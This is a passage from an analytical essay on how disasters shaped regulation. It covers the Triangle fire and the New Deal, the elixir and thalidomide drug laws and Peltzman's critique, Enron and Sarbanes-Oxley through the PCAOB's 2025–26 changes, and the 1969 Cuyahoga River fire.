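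The labour movement also deserves much of the credit for the laws that followed the fire. Its strikes had led to Price's inspections, and its leaders sat on the commission. Labor Arts notes that the garment workers' union, in turn, used the outrage over the fire to recruit members. By the mid-1920s collective bargaining had done much to improve pay and conditions in the industry, so the new laws were not the only cause of the improvement.

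### The link to the New Deal

Smith became governor in 1919 and appointed Perkins to the state's Industrial Commission, which had replaced the Industrial Board. In 1933 she became US Secretary of Labor under Franklin Roosevelt. Wagner entered the US Senate in 1927 and wrote the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects workers' right to organise. According to The Chief, a New York newspaper, Perkins later said that witnessing the fire had brought about "the birth of the New Deal", Roosevelt's programme of reform during the Depression.

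That is true of Perkins's career and, to a lesser extent, of Wagner's. Both had learned in New York how to use hearings and expert testimony to build support for a labour law. But Roosevelt would not have had his majorities in Congress without mass unemployment, and much of the New Deal, such as its banking and farm laws, had nothing to do with factories. Al Smith had learned the same things about factory conditions as Wagner and Perkins, but by 1936 he was campaigning against Roosevelt.

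## Thalidomide and the drug law that was already written

New York's reformers had to write most of their laws after the Triangle fire, while American drug reformers already had bills pending in Congress when disasters struck in 1937 and 1962. Both bills became law within a year. But the most important new rule in 1962 dealt with a problem that the disaster had not exposed.

### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

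Doctors had used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid, and the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The law did not require toxicity tests. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Patients had taken less than six of the 240 gallons that Massengill made.

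The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the rest only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. It didn't, so the agency could call it misbranded. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

By then, a bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. Ballentine writes that its supporters and opponents had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, but Congress still had not acted. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, was already campaigning for a stronger law. He used the elixir to also draw attention to older cases, such as dinitrophenol, a drug that had been killing and blinding people for years without leading Congress to change the law. Legislators added a section requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was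 safe before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938.

The remedy fitted the harm closely, since a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal. But the act let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, and the agency could extend this period only to 180 days.

### Kefauver's inquiry into drug prices

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the price of medicines. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes an earlier report on antibiotics that raised many of the same issues. By 1956 three manufacturers were making 47.4 per cent of all antibiotics, and marketing accounted for a third to a half of the price.

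The hearings examined whether drugs worked mainly because this affected what patients paid. As Peltzman (1973) summarises the argument in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a company could patent a minor variant of an existing drug and promote it with exaggerated claims. Doctors were not paying for the drug, so they had little reason to be sceptical, and by the time they learned its real value, the company had newer products to sell. A former medical director of a drug company told the subcommittee that firms "market so many of their failures".

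Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required companies to prove that new drugs were effective and to license their patents to competitors after three years. The industry and the American Medical Association fought the bill, and by the early summer of 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed the patent provisions and weakened much of the rest.

### Kelsey and the thalidomide application

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It was soon on sale in 46 countries, and *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* notes that the advertising described it as completely safe. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug can stop a baby's limbs from forming if the mother takes it during a short period early in pregnancy. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 birth defects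 worldwide.

An American company applied to the FDA in September 1960 for permission to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, who thought the safety data were inadequate. The drug could have gone on sale if she had not responded, so she had to keep telling the company that its application was incomplete. Clarke writes in the FDA article *50 Years Ago* that Kelsey refused to approve the drug. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) objects to the common claim that the FDA had rejected thalidomide, because the review was still under way when news of the birth defects arrived. Both accounts are right, because Kelsey withheld approval without issuing a final rejection.

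Ballentine credits the 1938 act with saving the United States from a thalidomide disaster. Kelsey's authority came from that act, but she had no evidence of birth defects when she first objected. A less stubborn reviewer could easily have let the deadline for objecting pass.

### How a harm abroad moved Congress

The German doctor Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to the birth defects in November 1961. The American doctor Helen Taussig heard about it from a student in January 1962 and went to Europe to investigate, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. Most Americans learned of it only after the Washington Post, tipped off by Kefauver's staff, published a front-page story about Kelsey on 15 July.

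By then the company had given thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors as an experimental drug, and the Embryo Project Encyclopedia estimates that 20,000 American patients took it. The FDA began a national campaign to recover the pills, and President Kennedy warned people to check their medicine cabinets. Officials eventually linked 17 births in the United States to the drug. These cases were few, but the European ones showed Americans what would probably have happened if Kelsey had given in. Her story also made it awkward for any senator to argue that the FDA had too much power.

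Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously, and Kennedy signed them on 10 October 1962, less than three months after the Post's story.

Countries with many more victims took longer to pass comparable laws. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs and, as *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* describes, a "yellow card" system for doctors to report adverse reactions. But companies submitted drugs to the committee voluntarily. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and it took effect only in 1971. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* points out that the act covered only new drugs. Britain began reviewing the thousands of older ones only in 1975 and finished in 1990.

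West Germany, where thalidomide harmed several thousand babies, amended its drug law in 1964 but did not require full proof of safety and efficacy until a 1976 act that took effect in 1978. Its parliament had passed the country's first general drug law in May 1961, six months before the manufacturer withdrew thalidomide, so legislators may have felt they had just dealt with the subject.

The number of victims therefore does not explain which country acted first. The bill already before Congress is a better explanation. Another possible explanation is that British governments had been reluctant to upset a drug industry that exported a great deal.

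### What the event revealed and what passed

| | What thalidomide revealed | What Kefauver's bill had sought | What passed in October 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices** | Nothing | Compulsory licensing of patents after three years | Almost nothing |
| **Efficacy** | Nothing, since the drug worked as a sedative | Proof that a new drug is effective | "Substantial evidence" of efficacy, from well-controlled clinical studies |
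| **Tests on patients** | Companies could hand out experimental drugs with little oversight | Not a main aim | FDA control of clinical trials |

The FDA drafted the provisions on clinical trials, and Kefauver added them to his bill after the scandal. Companies now had to send the agency a plan for each trial and the results of earlier tests, and the FDA could stop a trial at any point. The law also ended approval by default, so the FDA had to actively approve each new drug. Manufacturers had to report side effects promptly and mention them in their advertising.

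Charles Hooper and David Henderson are among the harshest critics of the mismatch between the thalidomide disaster and the 1962 drug rules. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, they argue that lawmakers used the disaster as an excuse for rules that would have done little or nothing to prevent it. Their article for the Cato Institute cites two drug researchers who believe that the FDA would have approved thalidomide even under the 1962 rules, partly because tests on the usual laboratory animals would not have revealed the danger. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* also notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice.

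This criticism is fair for the efficacy rule but goes too far for the whole law. Control over clinical trials would probably have reduced the number of Americans who took the drug before approval, whatever the animal tests showed. Reports of side effects might also have exposed the danger sooner. Even the efficacy rule could have helped a little, because a company that wanted to promote thalidomide for morning sickness would have had to study it in pregnant women under the FDA's supervision.

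### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the law's effects. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs made from a single compound that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, he assumed that companies gradually close the gap between the number of drugs they want on the market and the number they already have:

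$$n_t = k\,(N^*_t - N_{t-1})$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of new drugs in year $t$, $N_{t-1}$ is the number that companies had introduced by the end of the previous year, and $k$ is the share of the gap that they close in a year. The desired number, $N^*_t$, depends on how many prescriptions people bought and how much they spent on doctors about two years earlier. Peltzman fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. When he projected it forward, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than appeared, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

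Having fewer new drugs could still be an improvement if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually abandon a useless drug, so if new drugs before 1962 were often useless, their average market share should have fallen as they aged. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had on average 8.3 per cent of their market after one year and the same share after four. He estimated that buyers had wasted only about $0.4 million a year on each year's new drugs, while the law cost them about $42 million a year in lost consumer surplus, the difference between what a drug is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Adding up the losses over the life of the drugs, he concluded that the law was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

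### Objections to the estimate

Peltzman's projection is based on just 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His model explains that fall and predicts a recovery, but if introductions would have stayed at 27 a year without the law, the law would account for a drop of about 11 rather than 25.

He also compared the United States with Britain. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This is good evidence that the American law had some effect. But these ratios and his American counts together imply that British introductions also fell, by roughly a fifth, which suggests that part of the American decline had other causes. Peltzman replied that British companies also sold drugs in the United States, so the American law may have discouraged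 them as well.

His method for measuring waste is less convincing because it assumes that doctors and patients can recognise a useless drug within four years. Many patients recover without treatment, and others feel better because they expect to. A steady market share may therefore mean only that nobody has noticed the drug doesn't work. Reason, a magazine sympathetic to the study, predicted that the FDA would attack this assumption because the agency could not match the paper's technical quality. But the objection is legitimate because the result depends on the assumption.

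Peltzman checked his conclusion against expert opinion. He used the American Medical Association's evaluations to identify drugs that might be ineffective, or no better than cheaper ones. He found 16 among 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 among 94 from 1964–70, so the proportion fell from 20 per cent to just under 10. He discounted the change because it narrowly missed statistical significance and the estimated waste was still small compared with the benefits of new drugs. The paper leaves out the law's effects on safety, which he discussed in a longer study.

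### Later evidence on efficacy testing

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. According to Distillations, Congress did not give the agency enough money for its new duties. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate the older drugs, and by 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. That is far more than one would expect from Peltzman's results, partly because he left most combination drugs out of his calculations. The American Medical Association was especially critical of these combinations, and companies had been introducing many more of them than new compounds.

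Later trials also showed that doctors can badly misjudge a drug when they rely on experience. In the 1980s, doctors commonly prescribed encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The drugs visibly steadied the heartbeat, but in 1989 a randomised trial found that patients taking them were more than twice as likely to die as those taking a placebo.

None of this disproves Peltzman's claim that the law delayed or prevented some useful drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices, and that faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. These findings support quicker approval and more competition, but the vaccine makers still had to run large efficacy trials. The evidence therefore supports testing whether drugs work, but it doesn't settle how much testing is worth the delay.

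### What a ready proposal can do

The efficacy rule passed in 1962 largely because Kefauver already had a bill that contained it. Peltzman, citing an earlier history, doubted that Congress would have enacted the rule without thalidomide, and Kefauver died in August 1963. The proposal was coupled to a scandal it fit unusually loosely, since the scandal was about safety and the proposal had come from an inquiry into prices. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that attention to a single harmful drug can obscure the institutional history behind a reform. In this case, a history that began in July 1962 would make it hard to see why a law prompted by birth defects required proof that drugs work.

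*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic", much as critics later called the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 hasty. The charge doesn't fit the efficacy rule, which senators had been discussing for more than two years. It fits the controls on clinical trials better, because Congress added them within weeks, but those controls also matched the harm best.

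Kefauver's experience also shows that having a draft ready is not always enough. His patent proposals were as ready as the efficacy rule, but thalidomide gave him no new argument for them, and the industry had strong reasons to oppose them. *Orphans in the Market* notes that most of the provisions to increase price competition had disappeared by the time the bill passed. The new law made competition harder in one respect, because makers of generic copies of newer drugs often had to repeat expensive trials. Congress did not remove that obstacle until 1984.

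## Enron, Sarbanes-Oxley and the later retreat

It took a scandal to get Kefauver's bill through Congress. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which rewrote the American rules for company accounts and audits, followed two scandals about seven months apart. The Act is now more than twenty years old, which is long enough to see what happens to such a law once the public stops thinking about the scandals.

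### From Enron to a stalled bill

Enron, an energy trader based in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen would have risked losing much more than the audit fee if it had challenged the accounts.

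Ten congressional committees held more than forty hearings related to Enron, as Romano reports in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). On 24 April 2002 the Republican-controlled House of Representatives passed a bill by 334 votes to 90 after a single day of debate. The bill created a new regulator for auditors but left its structure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

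The Senate moved more slowly. Democrats controlled it by one vote, and Paul Sarbanes, who chaired its banking committee, wanted a stronger law. Committee members proposed 123 amendments, 77 of them from Phil Gramm, the senior Republican. Sarbanes needed until the end of May to satisfy his own party's members and several more weeks to win over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only certified accountant. The committee approved the bill by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June. Even then, the Democratic leader could only try for a vote after the August recess. Opponents told the *New York Times* that Enron's moment had "quickly passed".

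### What WorldCom added

On 25 June WorldCom, a telephone company, announced that it had hidden $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs by recording them as investments. The Senate took up Sarbanes's bill on 8 July and passed it a week later by 97 votes to 0. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July, while negotiators from the two houses were reconciling their bills. The negotiators adopted the Senate's version almost unchanged. On 25 July the House approved the final bill by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

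Enron alone might still have produced a law. The House had passed a bill two months before WorldCom's announcement, and the Senate committee had approved one a week before. But a vote in the autumn would have given opponents more time, and Republicans expected to weaken the Senate bill in the negotiations. Senator Jon Corzine, a member of the committee, said the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals that followed Enron. Enron alone would therefore most likely have led to a later and weaker law, closer to the House bill.

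The second scandal also made it harder to blame one rogue company. Enron's partnerships were so complicated that people could treat them as a freak case. WorldCom was in a different industry, used a much cruder trick and had the same auditor. Accounting scandals at other large companies had come to light between the two. From January to July 2002, 471 of the 613 business stories on the main network news programmes were about corporate scandals, compared with 52 of 489 in the same months of 2001. More than 80 per cent of the scandal stories presented the government as the source of a remedy.

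Opposition weakened too. The accounting industry practically stopped lobbying after WorldCom. The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported the Senate bill, while the US Chamber of Commerce, most of whose members are small firms, opposed it.

The WorldCom scandal can't fully explain the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley, because the stock market was collapsing at the same time. The S&P 500 lost more than a third of its value in a year and reached its summer low on 23 July, the day before negotiators finished the bill. Several senators cited the falling market as a reason to act, and all of them knew that congressional elections were due in November.

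### The main provisions

| Failure | Response in the act |
|---|---|
| The accounting profession largely policed itself | A Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors |
| Andersen earned more from Enron's other work than from its audit | Auditors may not sell their audit clients nine kinds of service, such as designing financial systems (section 201) |
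| Executives claimed not to know that their accounts were false | The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the accounts, with criminal penalties for knowingly false statements (sections 302 and 906) |
| WorldCom's managers could move billions between accounts without proper records | Managers must assess the company's internal controls each year, and the auditor must give its own opinion on them (section 404) |

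Internal controls are the checks that keep a company's books accurate, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments.

The ban on non-audit services was an old proposal. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC until early 2001, had pushed for a total ban in 2000 but settled for a partial one because the accountants had support from both parties in Congress. Two years later, he and his former chief accountant advised the Democrats who drafted the act. The ban on company loans to executives was much newer. Sarbanes's committee had preferred to require disclosure, but President Bush criticised the loans in a speech on 9 July, and three days later the Senate added a ban without debate.

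### Romano's "quack corporate governance"

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, wrote the best-known attack on the act. She set aside the oversight board and focused on four requirements: certification, the two bans, and a rule that only independent directors may sit on the audit committee, the part of a company's board that deals with the auditor. Until then, federal law had mostly made companies disclose information, while state law governed how they were run. No state required any of the four practices.

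Her central premise is that research did not support these requirements. She collected 16 studies of audit committees. Ten found no benefit from full independence, one had inconsistent results, and she considered three of the remaining five unreliable. Of 25 studies on non-audit services, 19 gave no reason for concern about the largest audit firms, and three of those found that the extra services improved audits. The one study of executive loans found that they slightly increased executives' shareholdings, the loans' usual purpose. Two studies of certification contradicted each other.

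She then argues that Congress never weighed this evidence. Of the 53 senators who spoke in the main debate, 28 mentioned audit committees, loans or certification, but nearly all of them were only listing what the bill contained. Three witnesses at the hearings referred to research that undermined the case for banning non-audit services, but no legislator followed it up. Romano's explanation is that the crisis discredited the groups most likely to object, and that legislators relied on policy entrepreneurs who presented their existing proposals as responses to Enron. Her most extreme example is a campaign finance law that had stalled before the scandal. It passed in 2002, although Enron's political donations had nothing to do with its bankruptcy.

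Romano's last premise is that the requirements were expensive, especially for small companies. In a survey about the internal control rules, companies with revenue above $5 billion expected to spend $2.9 million each on outside help, and those with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200. The small companies expected to spend at least 15 times as large a share of their revenue, though only ten of them replied. Romano concluded that Congress should make the four requirements optional and schedule a review of any law it passes in an emergency.

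Her account of the politics is convincing, but her evidence on effectiveness is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most of them looked for average effects on the quality of accounts, while the act aimed to prevent rare disasters. For example, a panel that Levitt had requested examined 126 audits, including 37 by firms that also sold the client non-audit services other than tax work, and found no harm in any of the 37. But if one in a hundred such audits were compromised, a sample of 37 would contain no compromised audits about 69 per cent of the time.

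Romano's evidence on costs and her evidence on benefits also concern different rules. The survey measured spending on internal controls, while the certification studies measured how share prices reacted to a separate SEC order of June 2002. Neither shows whether better controls prevent fraud. Her observation that the proposals were old partly weakens the charge of haste. The floor debate was hurried, but the SEC and the accountants had argued over non-audit services for years.

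### The replies and the evidence after ten years

Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, and Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, both questioned this verdict. Brown accepted that the act was unevenly drafted and had not gone through the usual scrutiny. He thought critics attacked it so fiercely because it rejected a theory popular among legal academics, that competition between states steadily improves corporate law. That may explain their tone, but it does not answer Romano's evidence. Brown also thought corporate governance seemed to have improved, and that the data were too limited to show whether some provisions cost more than they were worth.

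*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and found that the act's direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies, as Romano had said. The costs declined over time, however, partly because regulators changed how they applied the act. In 2007, for instance, new standards let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. Surveys of well-informed people suggested that the act had improved financial reporting. According to The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), the review found that many of the critics' dire predictions had not come true, but that an overall benefit was difficult to show.

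The effects of Sarbanes-Oxley are hard to measure, partly because most of its provisions applied to all listed companies at about the same time, leaving researchers without a good comparison group. Accounts may have become more reliable after 2002 because of the act, or because executives had just watched Enron and WorldCom collapse. The evidence therefore doesn't justify dismissing the act as "quack" or confidently calling it a success.

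### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, describes a cycle he calls the "regulatory sine curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). Investors are numerous, and few have enough at stake to follow accounting policy. A crisis gets their attention for a while, and a political entrepreneur uses it to pass a reform. Investors then lose interest, but the firms that bear the costs still have lobbyists and a strong reason to pay them. Officials start to apply the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and eventually the legislature cuts the law back.

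Downs also expected public interest to fade, but he thought the agencies created while enthusiasm was high would usually survive. Coffee's theory is more pessimistic because an agency can survive and still do very little.

The history of section 404 fits the theory fairly well. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for an auditor's opinion on internal controls for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. Congress permanently exempted them in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act. The JOBS Act of 2012 then gave most newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion up to five years without the auditor's opinion. Its supporters in both parties presented it as a way to help young companies raise money and hire people. In 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue. Coffee (2018) described changes in American financial regulation since the JOBS Act as almost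 entirely deregulatory.

Small companies did face disproportionate costs, so these exemptions don't prove that lobbying defeated the public interest. But Gates, in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, raises the possibility that stricter rules helped small companies by making investors trust them more. The retreat was also limited. Managers of exempt companies still had to assess their own controls, and large established companies, where a fraud would do the most damage, still needed an auditor's opinion on theirs.

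### The audit board in 2025 and 2026

The oversight board was nearly abolished in 2025. An earlier White House budget had proposed merging it into the SEC by 2022, according to Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*, but Congress did not agree. In 2025 Republicans put the merger into a huge budget bill, which the Senate could pass without the 60 votes that most legislation needs. *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, called the board's fate a minor detail unlikely to influence any votes on the bill. Coffee's theory would predict this lack of interest.

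The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who decides what may go into a budget bill, ruled against the provision on procedural grounds, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*.

The SEC could still change the board without Congress. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the board's existence but gave the SEC the power to dismiss its members at will. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair’s Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms* (2025) reports that the chair, Erica Williams, agreed to leave in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. In January 2026 the SEC named three new members and a new chairman, Jim Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the accounting firm EY (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). His auditing experience is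 useful in the job, but EY is one of the firms that the board inspects.

The board's budget also fell, from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million for 2026, after rising from $384.7 million in 2024, as Ho reports in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (2025). The chair's pay fell by 52 per cent and other members' by 42 per cent. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the board took fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026), Logothetis told staff to draft a request for comments on a delayed standard for audit firms' quality control. The request would probably ask which of the standard's requirements were unnecessary. In August 2026, Cohn reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor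 advocate and other offices* that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. The board remained active, however. By 1 October it had revised its agenda for new standards after its first public consultation on the subject, as Hagy reports in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026).

Some of the board's work may be moving to the SEC. In March 2026 the SEC began hiring for a new group to investigate auditors and breaches of the act, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer. Enforcement might not weaken as a result, because the act requires the board, but not the SEC, to keep its investigations secret until they end. The SEC's chief accountant complained that firms drag out cases to delay the publicity. However, the SEC has been cutting its enforcement staff.

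This looks like the middle of Coffee's cycle, when the law remains in force but officials apply it less vigorously. The timing fits his theory less well, because the board's budget was still growing 23 years after Enron and fell only after a new administration took office with a general policy of reducing regulation. A gradual loss of interest among investors would explain why so few people defended the board, but the change of government better explains the timing of the cuts. Coffee also doesn't specify how long the cycle lasts, so a retreat at almost any time can count as support for his theory.

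### Why some parts lasted longer

Coates and Srinivasan found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and its institutions had survived almost intact by 2014, despite severe criticism. Repealing a law normally requires both houses and the president, so the obstacles that delay new laws also protect existing ones. They protect requirements in the statute itself, such as certification, better than anything that depends on how vigorously an agency acts.

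Reliable funding also helps. After 1962 the FDA had to review thousands of older drugs without enough money from Congress. The act protects the oversight board from such neglect by letting it charge fees to listed companies and brokers, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget each year. But the SEC must approve the budget, which leaves the board exposed to an unsympathetic supervisor. The SEC cut the fees for 2026 by 18.4 per cent, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax".

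Laws also last longer when an organised group benefits from them. Section 404 created paid work for auditors. In the survey that Romano cites, companies expected the auditor's opinion on their controls to raise audit fees by 38 per cent on average. Accounting firms therefore have a financial reason to defend that requirement even if investors forget about it. They have much less reason to defend the board, which inspects and disciplines them. This may partly explain why the board has been more vulnerable than section 404.

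Compliance costs can also give companies a reason to keep a law. A company that has already built its control systems saves less from repeal than it would have saved if the law had never passed, and it may not want new competitors to avoid the expense. The exemptions fit this pattern, since they mainly helped small companies that had not yet had to pay for the auditor's opinion and companies that had not yet gone public. But these companies also had the strongest cost-based case for relief, so the pattern does not show which consideration persuaded Congress.

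Romano's proposal to review emergency laws after a few years could remove provisions that don't work, such as a loan ban that nobody debated. But it has a serious drawback if Coffee is right that investors will have stopped paying attention by then and the regulated firms will not. If the law expired unless legislators voted to renew it, opponents would only need to block the renewal.

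## The Cuyahoga River fire and long-tolerated pollution

Unlike the debts that Enron hid until shortly before it collapsed, the pollution of the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio, was visible to anyone. The river had been filthy for about a century and occasionally caught fire. A fire in June 1969 did so little damage that the local newspapers hardly covered it. It became famous mostly through what people said about it afterwards, and many Americans now believe it led Congress to pass the Clean Water Act of 1972. According to the University of Cincinnati's *The burning river that fueled a US green movement* (2025), a BBC article still presents the river as the origin of the country's environmental movement.

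### A small fire on a river that often burned

Shortly before noon on Sunday, 22 June 1969, oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River caught fire under two railway bridges. The flames reportedly reached five storeys, but firefighters had them under control within half an hour, according to *Fables of the Cuyahoga* (Adler, 2002). The fire killed nobody and did about $50,000 of damage, nearly all of it to one bridge. The *Plain Dealer*, one of Cleveland's two daily papers, gave it five paragraphs on page 11-C. Photographers had arrived too late to catch the flames, and the other daily, the *Cleveland Press*, printed a captioned photograph of the damaged track.

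In *Perceptions of the Burning River*, Stradling and Stradling (2008) found from old newspapers that the river had burned at least nine times before. Several of the earlier fires were much worse.

| Fire | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **1912** | Five men dead; five tugs, a yacht and three dry docks destroyed | Editorials about the "menace" of the river |
| **1936** | A railway bridge damaged and one worker burned | The fire chief asked for a new fire boat |
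| **1948** | About $100,000 of damage, two bridges badly damaged (one of them put out of use) and a local power cut | Business leaders proposed river patrols and equipment to remove oil |
| **1952** | $500,000 to $1.5 million of damage, including three tugs and a shipyard's dry docks | A local crackdown on polluters |
| **1969** | About $50,000 of damage to two railway bridges | No new city programme, but national fame |

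The 1952 fire did at least ten times as much damage as the 1969 fire. It killed nobody, probably only because it started on a Saturday, when few shipyard employees were at work.

Clevelanders responded to the earlier fires but saw them as a threat to business. In 1948 the city studied ways to remove oil slicks, and an oil company employee in Philadelphia warned that sinking the oil with sand would kill every animal in the water. The *Press* replied that this shouldn't be much of a problem in the Cuyahoga. After the 1952 fire, the paper raised concerns about insurance rates and about shipowners who might moor their vessels elsewhere for the winter. The fires were already a problem in Kingdon's sense because people expected somebody to act. But the obvious remedies were fire boats and safer fuel storage, and few people thought the river itself needed protection.

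None of these fires led to a national law. Congress did respond once to harbour fires elsewhere, passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1924 after oil caught fire on the Hudson River in 1921 and destroyed a ship. The act banned oil discharges at sea but did not cover factories or inland rivers such as the Cuyahoga.

### How the fire became a symbol

The day after the 1969 fire, Mayor Carl Stokes toured the site with his utilities director, Ben Stefanski, and newspapers covered the visit. Stokes, the first Black mayor of a large American city, announced a formal complaint against the state of Ohio, which issued permits that let factories discharge waste into the river. Under Ohio law, a factory with a valid permit could not be charged with creating a public nuisance, so the city had little power over it. State officials replied that Cleveland's own failing sewers were a major source of the oil.

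Stokes had practical reasons to draw attention to the fire, since he wanted the state to control the factories and needed money for sewers. But he did not make the fire nationally famous on his own. Three days after the fire, a *New York Times* editorial on the deteriorating environment discussed a mass death of fish in the Rhine but did not mention Cleveland.

The national story came mainly from *Time* magazine. On 1 August it ran a short essay on polluted urban rivers that said the Cuyahoga "oozes rather than flows" and had "burst into flames" a few weeks earlier, nearly destroying two bridges. The photograph below it showed a boat surrounded by fire. It was taken in 1952, but the caption did not give the date, and Stradling and Stradling could not determine whether the editors made a mistake or knowingly chose the better picture. Readers had good reason to think that the river had become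 so dirty that it had caught fire for the first time.

Politicians then used the story. Stokes told a Senate subcommittee in April 1970 that the fire had made the Cuyahoga a symbol of polluted rivers. That December his brother Louis, a congressman, told the House about the fire while supporting a bill that included a study of the river. He put the damage at almost $100,000, about twice the original estimate. *National Geographic* featured the river the same month but gave the wrong month for the fire.

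Later accounts exaggerated the fire much more. A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) journal claimed in 1990 that people had watched it on television. One environmental history said the river burned for eight days. Carol Browner, who ran the EPA in the 1990s, said she would never forget a photograph of the flames from the summer of 1969. No photograph of those flames is known, so she was probably remembering the photograph from 1952.

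The fire is closer to what Kingdon called a symbol than to a focusing event as Birkland defined it. It was sudden, but it was neither rare for this river nor very harmful, and most of the country heard about it weeks after local officials did.

### What had changed since 1952

Stradling and Stradling attribute much of the fire's later fame to deindustrialisation. In 1950 about 42 per cent of Cleveland's workers had jobs in manufacturing, many of them close to the river. Over the next twenty years the city lost 60,000 manufacturing jobs, and Standard Oil closed its refinery there in 1966. People who no longer earned a living from the riverside factories, or no longer knew anyone who did, were more readily disgusted by what the factories had done to the water.

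This explains the growth of the legend in the 1970s and 1980s better than it explains the article in *Time*. The magazine's readers were spread across the country, and American manufacturing employment did not peak until 1979. Clevelanders, who had seen the decline firsthand, were also slow to adopt the fire as a symbol. Hundreds of people wrote to Stokes about the environment in the months after the fire, but few mentioned the Cuyahoga. Most of the letter writers were suburban children doing school assignments, and they cared more about dirty air and the closed beaches on Lake Erie.

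Adler gives more weight to rising wealth. He draws on the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution grows as a society industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to demand cleaner surroundings. The two explanations are compatible. Both predict that Americans would mind a burning river more in 1969 than in 1952, but neither explains why they singled out the Cuyahoga.

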